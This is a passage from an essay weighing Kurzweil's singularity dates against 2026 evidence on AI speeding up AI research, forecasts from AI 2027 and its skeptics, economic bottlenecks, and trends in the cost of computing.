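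METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80 percent figure is a judgment by well-informed people that outsiders can't check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

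Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In April 2026 they estimated that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times the year before, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. There are good reasons to discount such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of the survey in it. METR also noted that people are bad at judging this sort of thing. A skeptic in *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, cited an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them.

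METR's own measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers are far lower. One study found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

A large speed-up in coding can still mean a modest speed-up in research. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half four times as fast, the week's work takes five eighths of a week, a speed-up of 1.6 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for AI research labor as a whole. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also estimate about 1.7 from METR's figures for Anthropic, but they measure how much faster the models improve, which isn't quite the same as how much faster researchers work.

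OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that by August its model Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures show how fast researchers' habits are changing, but their discoveries may not have grown in proportion to their use of AI.

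METR's other work that autumn points the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

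I think there is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company, though by less than its employees believe. The evidence on whether the loop will take off is much weaker, because people still direct most of the work. A company that adds AI labor to its human labor should move faster for a while even if r is 0.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR looked for bottlenecks or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration and saw none. That gives the fast forecasts some support, but we would need to see the full loop running to learn r.

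### Who expects it, and when

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading company and then becomes superintelligent, both during 2027. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that people took the scenario seriously partly because his earlier essay predicting the years up to 2026 had proved fairly accurate.

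The AI 2027 team had to clarify in January 2026 that they were never confident of that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. They have since moved their dates several times. They track milestones such as the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give it up. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo thought this was as likely to come before late 2029 as after. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Even so, by April Kokotajlo had moved his date up to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent.

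A simple calculation in the August update shows where such dates come from. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected this gain to double every five months, and an automated coder to correspond to a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Starting from METR's lowest speed-up of 1.04, a gain of 0.04, would take almost nine doublings and delay the date only until spring 2030.

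Kurzweil's argument about the brain has the same strength and weakness. A large error in the starting point shifts the forecast by only a few doublings, but the whole forecast depends on the doubling time. Kokotajlo's five months come partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, which the group itself thinks are biased upward. The two survey figures are also different kinds of average, since the 1.25 is a median for heavy users and the 4 is a geometric mean.

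The newest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's study. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, and all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50 percent chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote the update hurriedly and may have made modeling errors. It is also a large change to base on one study, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3.

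Leaders at the AI laboratories also expect superintelligence soon. Sam Altman, who thinks the singularity has already begun, has named March 2028 as OpenAI's internal goal for an automated AI researcher, though he admits the company may miss it. OpenAI needs investors to believe in fast progress, so his optimism is weak evidence by itself. The forecast of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, is harder to discount because the prospect alarms him. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

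The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had changed his mind over the previous three months. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

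AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and Patel argues that AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians settle conjectures as a means to understanding, while AI companies mostly want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter and will use one that nobody understands.

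He illustrates this with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many researchers already knew about its central component, attention, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that constantly tried combinations of known ideas might have found it.

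I find this persuasive about the kind of ability required, but less so about the speed. Checking a proof takes a computer little work, while testing a training recipe can tie up a great many chips, and several of the objections to fast forecasts start from that need for chips. Patel's claim is also narrower than its headline suggests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who sees nothing of the kind at work by agreeing that today's models lack basic learning abilities and can't simply take over office jobs. His forecast requires them to automate AI research first and acquire the missing abilities afterward.

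Later that month, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a more skeptical researcher. Their views were closer than Patel had expected (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50 percent that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20 percent.

### Why wait until 2045?

Patel and Kurzweil largely agree about the end of this decade. Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to what Kurzweil's book predicts for 2029. They disagree about what happens between then and 2045.

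Suppose, in the growth model, that AI takes over all AI research in 2029, that the first doubling of research then takes a year, and that r stays constant. If r is 1.2, software becomes a million times more efficient by 2036, without any better chips. If r is exactly 1, that takes until 2049, and if r is 0.5, it takes two and a half million years. Reaching that level in 2045 requires an r of about 1.03. In reality r would change, and a further millionfold improvement in software may not be possible. But if the loop works even moderately well, most of the change should come long before 2045. If it works badly, Kurzweil's date depends mostly on better hardware.

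In 2024 Kurzweil told Peter Diamandis that the singularity is a merger and has to wait for the connection to the brain. That fits his book of that year, but he couldn't have given the same answer in 2005, when he still treated the merger as only a precursor to the singularity. He is free to define the word as he likes, but his answer doesn't address Good and Vinge's question of when machines would surpass people.

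Kurzweil could have made a better argument for the delay. Joining brains to computers takes surgery, animal experiments and long clinical trials, and a million AI researchers in a data center can't make a patient heal faster. The merger might therefore take until 2045 or later, however fast software improves. But machines would then be far more intelligent than unenhanced humans for a decade or more. This conflicts with Kurzweil's version of the singularity, which was supposed to differ from Vinge's because people would keep up. If superintelligent machines could instead solve the engineering quickly, the merger should come well before 2045.

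Kurzweil's two dates fit together best if the loop is weak, so that AI reaches expert level around 2029 and then keeps improving at roughly the steady pace of his graph. That may well happen, but a definition of the singularity is not a reason to expect it.

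## The case that it will come later or not at all

Kurzweil's skeptics dispute different parts of his forecast. Some think AI won't match people by 2029. Others accept that it might but deny that runaway progress would follow, and a few doubt only that anyone will usefully connect a brain to a computer. Many of their arguments are ten or twenty years old, and AI has since done things that some of them ruled out. An argument that has failed against the 2029 forecast can still be a good argument against the one for 2045.

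### Exponential curves that flatten

The physicist Theodore Modis has argued since the early 2000s that Kurzweil mistakes the start of an S-curve for an exponential. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply exponentially until they run short of grass, and early on, you can't tell from their numbers how much grass there is. Kurzweil had used lists of historical turning points that Modis had collected to argue that change is accelerating. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis argued that an S-curve described such data better, and that the pace of change was already near its peak.

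The mathematics of the S-curve explains why this dispute is so hard to settle. In the standard version, the growth rate is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − N/K), where N is the present level and K is the ceiling. Suppose a quantity far below its ceiling doubles every 18 months. When it reaches 1 percent of the ceiling, the doubling time is 18.2 months, a change nobody would notice. At 10 percent it is only 20 months. But from there the quantity takes just nine and a half years to reach 90 percent, where growth has almost stopped. Growth in computing could therefore look normal in 2035 and have nearly stopped by 2045, and no data available in 2026 can rule that out.

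Kurzweil answers that new technologies link the S-curves into a chain. Modis responds that such a chain tends to form one larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Kurzweil accepts that there is a ceiling but puts it very far away. When Quiggin posted *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a draft of his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, a reader named Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil with a calculation from the book. The particles in a 2.2-pound rock change state often enough to perform about 10⁴² calculations per second, if somebody could organize them. Reaching that rate from the human brain's 10¹⁶ would take 86 doublings, or 115 years at one doubling every sixteen months.

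So the laws of physics leave plenty of room, but engineers may not be able to use it at a price anyone will pay. Another reader objected that anyone who admits there is a limit is only guessing where it lies.

Predictions that computing will soon reach a limit have a poor record, though. Quiggin noted in his draft that on current trends transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years, and that the industry had plans for perhaps another 100-fold increase in computing power. From then to 2023, by Kurzweil's figures, the computing that a dollar buys grew 11,200-fold. This history is a fair reason to discount the S-curve objection for the three years left until 2029, but a much weaker one for the two decades to 2045, when at least one new technology will probably have to arrive on time.

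The writer Kevin Kelly argued that the singularity always seems near because an exponential curve has no special point. Wherever people stand on it, the past looks flat and the future looks steep. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he didn't mean a point where the curve reaches infinity. This doesn't answer Kelly's main point, because nobody can get a date from the curve without first choosing a threshold.

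The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, was less worried about Kurzweil's exponential trend for transistors than about his claim to see the same kind of trend elsewhere, such as in economic output and the resolution of brain imaging. That doubt matters most for the merger, because it depends on more than better chips.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but denied that it would happen by 2045.

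Allen and Greaves pointed out that Kurzweil's law extends a past trend and, unlike a law of physics, can stop holding. They also argued that running existing software faster would never be enough. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks the rest of the argument into steps. The missing software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045 because of what they called the complexity brake: the more scientists learn about intelligence, the more complicated the next layer turns out to be.

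The brain's complexity might greatly slow efforts to understand it. According to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that working through the interactions among two million neurons in the visual cortex would take around ten million years, even if the work sped up in line with Moore's law.

Koch himself saw a way around this problem, which is to group the parts into modules, as engineers do to understand complicated circuits. A thousand parts have 499,500 possible pairs. If the parts form ten modules of a hundred, and only whole modules interact, there are 49,500 pairs inside the modules and 45 between them. The saving is much greater when larger groups of parts can interact. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the brain is modular enough for the approach to work.

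Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. His main argument, excerpted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), is that the brain must repeat a small number of patterns many times, because its design has to fit in the genome. If every structure in the brain were unique, as Allen had suggested, the design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome holds only tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed, which is one byte for every few million connections.

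The argument puts a useful limit on the length of the genetic instructions for a brain, but short instructions can still be very hard to understand. Genes produce a brain through years of chemistry and growth, and nobody can work out the result from the genes alone. Kurzweil also conceded that experience adds a lot of information to a brain, and said the same was true of AI systems.

That remark has held up better than the argument about the genome. Today's AI gets nearly all its abilities from training on data and almost none from neuroscience. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) similarly argued about brain scanning that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves were probably right that scientists were only scraping the surface of human cognition, but an AI still solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The claim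 that advanced software needs a prior theory of the mind is the clearest example of an objection that progress in AI has undermined.

A simpler version of the claim, that raw processing power would not solve the interesting problems, has fared no better. Readers made this argument in response to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), an earlier post by Quiggin. One said that computers had become vastly faster since the late 1980s, yet dictating to one was still nowhere near practical. Dictation has since become practical, mostly because of faster chips and far more data.

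The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has since restated the objection for machines that improve themselves. She argues that nobody can specify which operations a machine would have to perform to build something smarter than people, because nobody knows how to build such a thing. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that the same reasoning would have ruled out every technology in advance, since nobody could have given exact instructions for making an invention before it existed. Häggström is right about the logic, but Hattiangadi's observation does count against people who are very sure of a particular year, because they are putting a date on a step that nobody can yet describe.

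Allen and Greaves aimed the complexity brake at human-level AI, where it has mostly failed, but it still applies to the merger and may prove right about Kurzweil's date of 2045. A company can train a language model without knowing how the neocortex works, but a device that adds artificial layers to the neocortex has to exchange signals with it, and a person or an AI has to work out what those signals mean.

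### Ideas that get harder to find

Even if AI takes over AI research, it may find, as human researchers have, that further progress takes more and more effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

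People often cite these figures as proof that self-improving AI would slow down. But in the growth model, what matters is r, the number of doublings in performance per doubling of research. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, far above the dividing line of 1. (The model counts all past research, and the study counts research in each year, but after decades of steady growth the two rise at a similar rate. Spending on chip factories also did some of the work.)

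For the economy as a whole, r is much lower than for chipmaking. If income per person grows by 2 percent a year, it rises by less than a third over the 13 years in which research doubles, so r is a little under 0.4. A loop that ran through the entire economy at that rate would slow with every round. Both sides can therefore cite the same study, and the dispute depends on whether AI research is more like chipmaking or the rest of the economy.

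The computer scientist Toby Walsh listed several reasons for doubt in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). One is that a machine could go on improving itself forever and still not get very far. If the first redesign makes it 10 percent better, the second 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent, and so on, it will never be even 25 percent better than it was at the start. He also thinks people confuse speed with intelligence. A dog whose brain ran a million times faster probably still wouldn't play chess.

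Walsh's dog argument works well against Kurzweil's habit of treating a millionfold increase in computing as a millionfold increase in intelligence. It works less well against AI companies, which use extra computing to train new models as well as to run old ones faster. Walsh also does not deny that machines will match people. His book *2062* is named after the year by which the AI experts he surveyed thought there was a 50% chance of this happening.

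Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, has made the case with a calculation that assumes the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as capable as the team that built it could do twice the work, so it would design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 percent as intelligent as itself. But the calculation assumes that each machine starts from nothing. Real researchers start from the previous design and improve it, so a machine that could not have invented itself might still produce a better successor.

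The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives the fullest statement of this kind of skepticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. The singularity hypothesis is that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is vastly more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such long-lasting acceleration is an unusual prediction that needs strong evidence. His reasons for doubt include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks, and physical limits. He also notes that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

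This last argument depends on the units. A chess rating that rises by the same number of points each decade looks linear, but a fixed lead in points means a fixed advantage over the weaker player, so each generation reliably beats the one before. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. METR's study of Anthropic is some evidence of acceleration, but it covers one year at one company, and the hypothesis requires acceleration to continue for much longer.

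In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, the economist Robin Hanson writes that diminishing returns slow growth as innovators exhaust the easy ideas, but that growth also speeds up because a larger economy can explore more ideas. Evidence has to settle which effect is stronger, and he finds that the balance has changed before, with the coming of farming and of industry. If a third transition followed the pattern, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster, and an economy that doubles every 15 years would then double every three weeks to three months. Two past transitions are not many to base this on, but they show that a long run of steady growth can end with an acceleration.

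### Bottlenecks in the economy

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, five in the laboratory and five in trials on patients. If AI makes the laboratory work a thousand times faster, five years shrink to less than two days. The drug still takes five years to reach patients, so the whole process is only twice as fast. A reader of Quiggin's 2005 post used this principle against Kurzweil under its usual name in computing, Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

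1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. This table gives the result for three kinds of job.

| Share of the work that stays slow | The rest becomes 10 times faster | The rest becomes 1,000 times faster | The rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 percent | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1 percent | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

When half the work stays slow, replacing a very good AI with a superhuman one makes almost no difference. Another reader in the same discussion, who had sold graphics software to printers for 13 years, said the time to process a job had halved about once a decade, rather than every two years as processor speeds might suggest, because disks and memory improved more slowly.

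A company can get around a slow step by finding a substitute, such as a trial design that gives results sooner, or by running more jobs at once. Amdahl's law limits how fast each drug can be developed but not how many can be developed at the same time, so AI could supply a hundred times as many candidates if there were enough patients and money for the trials.

William Nordhaus's economics paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) centers on how easily information and computing can replace other inputs, such as labor and ordinary machines. If replacement is easy, cheap computing spreads through the economy and growth keeps speeding up. Otherwise, the scarce inputs limit growth, and spending shifts toward them.

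Nordhaus then looked for signs that the first of these was happening. If it were, households would be spending a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest, and productivity would be accelerating. Capital would be taking a rising share of national income, and computers and software would make up a rising share of all capital. Most of the tests came out negative. The two capital measures had been rising, but so slowly that the economy would take something like a century to reach the threshold.

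Nordhaus's tests are good for checking whether a singularity had begun, but much less informative about whether one is coming. Computing would become a close substitute for labor only once AI could do most jobs, and until then the economy would look ordinary. His data also end before the spread of generative AI.

Quiggin had reached the same central question with a shorter argument in his 2005 review, where he asked how demand for computing responds to its price, which economists call the elasticity. If people buy exactly twice as much when the price halves, the elasticity is one and computing keeps its share of spending. If they buy less than that, the share shrinks, and computing ends up almost free and almost irrelevant to growth. If they buy more, the share rises until the economy grows at the pace of computing.

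He noted that communications had already gone through such a change around 1990, when the industry went digital and its technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent. If a sector growing at 70 percent makes up 5 percent of an economy whose other sectors grow at 2 percent, total growth is about 5.4 percent. If the sector makes up half, total growth is 36 percent. Stable growth requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

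He also complained that Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. A reader blamed publishing contracts rather than technology, since a local edition or a legal download would have solved the problem. But such contracts are also a bottleneck that computers don't remove.

Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, writing that it had anticipated nearly all the claims now being made. The subtitle compared superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away, but his actual view is less dismissive. A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) accepted that superintelligent agents would take over the economy if they became a reality. He thought it a bit more plausible that AI would transform coding and mathematics, leave other fields largely unaffected,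 and cost its investors most of their money, though he added that "no one can tell for sure."

So far the economic record favors the skeptics. The Foundation for American Innovation checked American growth from 2002 to 2024 and found no acceleration of the kind Kurzweil expected. Output grew by more than 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledges a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

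In an analysis mostly finished in June 2026, Federal Reserve economists found that AI's effect on total productivity growth still appeared small (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Productivity had picked up recently, but for reasons that probably predated generative AI. They also found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom. The effect is small because the United States imports about three quarters of the extra equipment and construction. Furman deliberately leaves out any effect of the AI itself on productivity, saying only that the signs of one are "debatable and not large". The 0.3 percent would be the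 same if the computers were useless, so it isn't evidence of a bottleneck.

Other numbers in his article suggest that one of Nordhaus's signs is appearing, with capital shifting toward computing much faster than when Nordhaus checked. Spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about 2.5 percent of GDP, while other private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. If Quiggin's second scenario is right, this shift will prove to be a bubble.

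In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should expect a large gap between AI's abilities and its effects. They treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by firms and institutions as separate stages. The speed of adoption depends on how quickly people change the way they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and the need to gain experience slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they don't think superintelligence is a useful way to picture its future.

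This argument fits the productivity figures well, and it allows for AI to excel at mathematics while offices change slowly. It fits the AI companies less well, because they write the tools, need no regulator's permission to use them on their own research, and have adopted them within months. An intelligence explosion could start in those companies even if the rest of the economy had not changed, though it would still need chips and electricity from outside.

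Fisher and Severini argue that disputes like this one are mostly about the history of technology, not the machines. People who compare AI with electricity will expect decades of adjustment, while those who compare it with a new population of workers will not, since workers can adapt to an existing office. The comparison with workers becomes more accurate as AI learns to do whole jobs, so the slow effect of today's systems is only a modest guide to the effect of later ones.

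### The skeptics' dates

By 2026 many skeptics no longer denied that AI could match people, but argued about when it would. After Sam Altman declared that the singularity had begun, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported that experts disagreed with him because AI could not yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. METR's findings at Anthropic three months later are a step toward AI that can make itself smarter, but even Patel agrees that AI still cannot learn as it goes.

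Naam argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion is not imminent, in a piece that the economist Noah Smith published on his blog. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) has since come to doubt that discussions of AI safety should center on such an event. Both positions are compatible with continued progress in AI.

Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at only about 20 percent. Patel quotes his reason, which is that the software loop would have to continue across many orders of magnitude while the supply of real-world data, as well as chips, stayed roughly fixed. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would.

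He still expects AI to advance quickly. His median date for full automation is 2040, meaning he sees an even chance of it by then. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

Erdil has also changed his forecast. In April 2025 he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI would take another three decades, and Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) summarized their dates as "2045+". Nineteen months later his median was at least five years earlier. The two forecasts may not describe exactly the same milestone, but his dates clearly moved earlier, as Kokotajlo's did over the same year.

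Erdil's median of 2040 is 11 years later than Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, but five years earlier than his date for the singularity. Erdil also doubts that there will be an explosion before 2029. If he is right, machines will probably be able to do all human work before 2045, but human brains could still have no useful connection to them by that year.

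## Whether computing still follows the curve, and what it buys

Computing is still getting cheaper at an exponential rate, though recent measurements put the pace somewhat below Kurzweil's. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of recent progress in AI, which is a bigger problem for his argument. Most has come from better algorithms and from companies spending far more every year, and his chart shows neither.

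### How fast chips are getting cheaper

The newest measurement, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, covers 24 AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, Epoch divides the computing power of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

A chip that sells in large numbers therefore counts for more than a rare one. By this measure, the amount of computing a dollar bought grew 49 percent a year, doubling every 21 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 17 to 28 months. That interval includes the 18-month doubling time that fits Kurzweil's whole curve since 1939, but just excludes his figure of 16 months.

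Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, Nvidia's 2025 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 chip and does about 200 times as much computing. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, again an average of one doubling every 21 months.

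Estimates from older studies vary widely. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found slower growth for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* cites Nordhaus's estimate of 55 percent a year since 1940, which is close to Kurzweil's long-run rate. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, with data up to early 2017, includes the slowest estimate. It also explains that recent trends are hard to measure because a tenfold error in the data hardly matters over many decades but can ruin an estimate for the last five years.

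| Source | What it follows | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | Best machine available, 2005 to 2023 | 16 months |
| Nordhaus, cited by AI Impacts | Computers since 1940 | 19 months |
| Epoch AI, newest estimate | Average AI chip bought, 2023 to 2025 | 21 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier study | GPUs used for machine learning | 25 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier study | GPUs in general | 30 months |
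| AI Impacts | One dataset, to early 2017 | 44 months |

At Epoch's newest rate, the computing a dollar buys would grow about 600-fold between 2029 and 2045, compared with 4,100-fold at Kurzweil's rate. With 600-fold growth, software and spending would have to contribute a further factor of about 1,700 to reach a millionfold increase.

### Which machines are on the chart

Kurzweil labels his chart "best achieved price-performance", so it shows record holders rather than typical computers. The records run from Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e of 2023, according to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025). The investor Steve Jurvetson publishes an extended version of the chart. He writes in steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) that there are "thousands of invisible dots below the line", including everything Intel has made in the past 15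 years. His chart covers a gain of 10²¹ in 128 years, or a doubling every 22 months, and its top right dot is a prediction for 2026.

Plotting only the record-setting machines is a reasonable way to show what the best hardware costs, but the machines at the end of the chart are of a different kind from those in the middle. A TPU is built to multiply large grids of numbers, which suits AI very well but most other software badly. The recent part of the curve is therefore better evidence about AI than about computing in general.

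The choice of number format can also change the slope. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, which have about seven decimal digits, so that old and new chips are comparable. AI works well with much less precise numbers, and chips can process more of those per second. Counting 32-bit operations on old machines and 8-bit operations on new ones therefore adds growth that comes only from the change of format. Epoch corrects for this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits.

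A chip's rated speed can depend heavily on which operations are counted. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay about Kurzweil's chart, lists a $1,600 gaming card at 83 trillion operations per second. A reader pointed out that the same card can in theory reach 1,321 trillion, if one counts 8-bit operations on its special AI circuits and includes a trick for skipping zeros. The second figure is 16 times the first, a difference equal to more than five years of growth on Kurzweil's curve.

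The last machine Kurzweil plotted has a top speed of 393 trillion operations per second, using 8-bit numbers. If the switch from 32-bit numbers accounts for a factor of four in the growth he plots since 2005, removing it lengthens the doubling time from 16 months to 19. His later figure of half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, for a new Nvidia chip, probably relies on numbers with even fewer bits. Epoch's data for the first Blackwell chips work out to about 270 billion calculations per second per dollar with 4-bit numbers and 67 billion with 16-bit numbers.

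Prices are uncertain too. Google rents out its TPUs and had hardly begun to sell them, so the essay estimated a price of $4,730 for the v5e, partly from rental rates. Kurzweil's figure of 135 billion calculations per dollar implies a price of about $2,900, if he assumed the same chip speed. Epoch values Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its suppliers but Nvidia's at the market price, which includes a large profit. On that basis, a recent TPU gives two and a half times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's best chip. A price war could raise the curve for a while without better chips, and a shortage could flatten it.

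The essay argues that the curve still bends upward, as Kurzweil thought in 2001, and that a dollar might buy about 1,000 times more computing by 2030. So far the evidence is against this. By Epoch's measure, computing per dollar rose 2.5-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Another reader, an AI researcher who used to design chips, noted that the 100-fold gains ending in 2003, 2012 and 2023 took six, nine and eleven years. These figures imply that the doubling time grew from 11 months to 16 and then to 20.

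MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* shows that processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, and that a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book relied on an industry projection that turned out to be wrong. Manufacturers responded to the slowdown by putting several processors on each chip. This fits Kurzweil's claim that a new approach takes over when an old one stalls, but it helps only programs that can divide their work among many processors. AI programs can do this very well, so the limitation matters less for his forecast.

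### Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms

Kurzweil uses the chart to explain the progress of AI as a whole, but cheaper computing is only one of three sources of growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, finds that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before. Multiplying these two rates gives annual growth of 5.2-fold, close to the measured rate.

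Better algorithms add to this growth. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, an older dashboard, estimates that in language models they have the same effect as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. That equals a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold increase in computing power each year, with a midpoint of about threefold.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run. A year later, on these trends, it spends $350 million, does 5.2 times as many calculations, and uses better algorithms to get three times as much out of each calculation. Matching that result with the old algorithms would have taken almost 16 times the computing of the first run. Because the contributions multiply, they add up when expressed as doublings.

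| Source of growth | Growth in one year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.49 times | 0.6 |
| More spending | 3.5 times | 1.8 |
| Better algorithms | About 3 times | 1.6 |
| All together | About 16 times | 4.0 |

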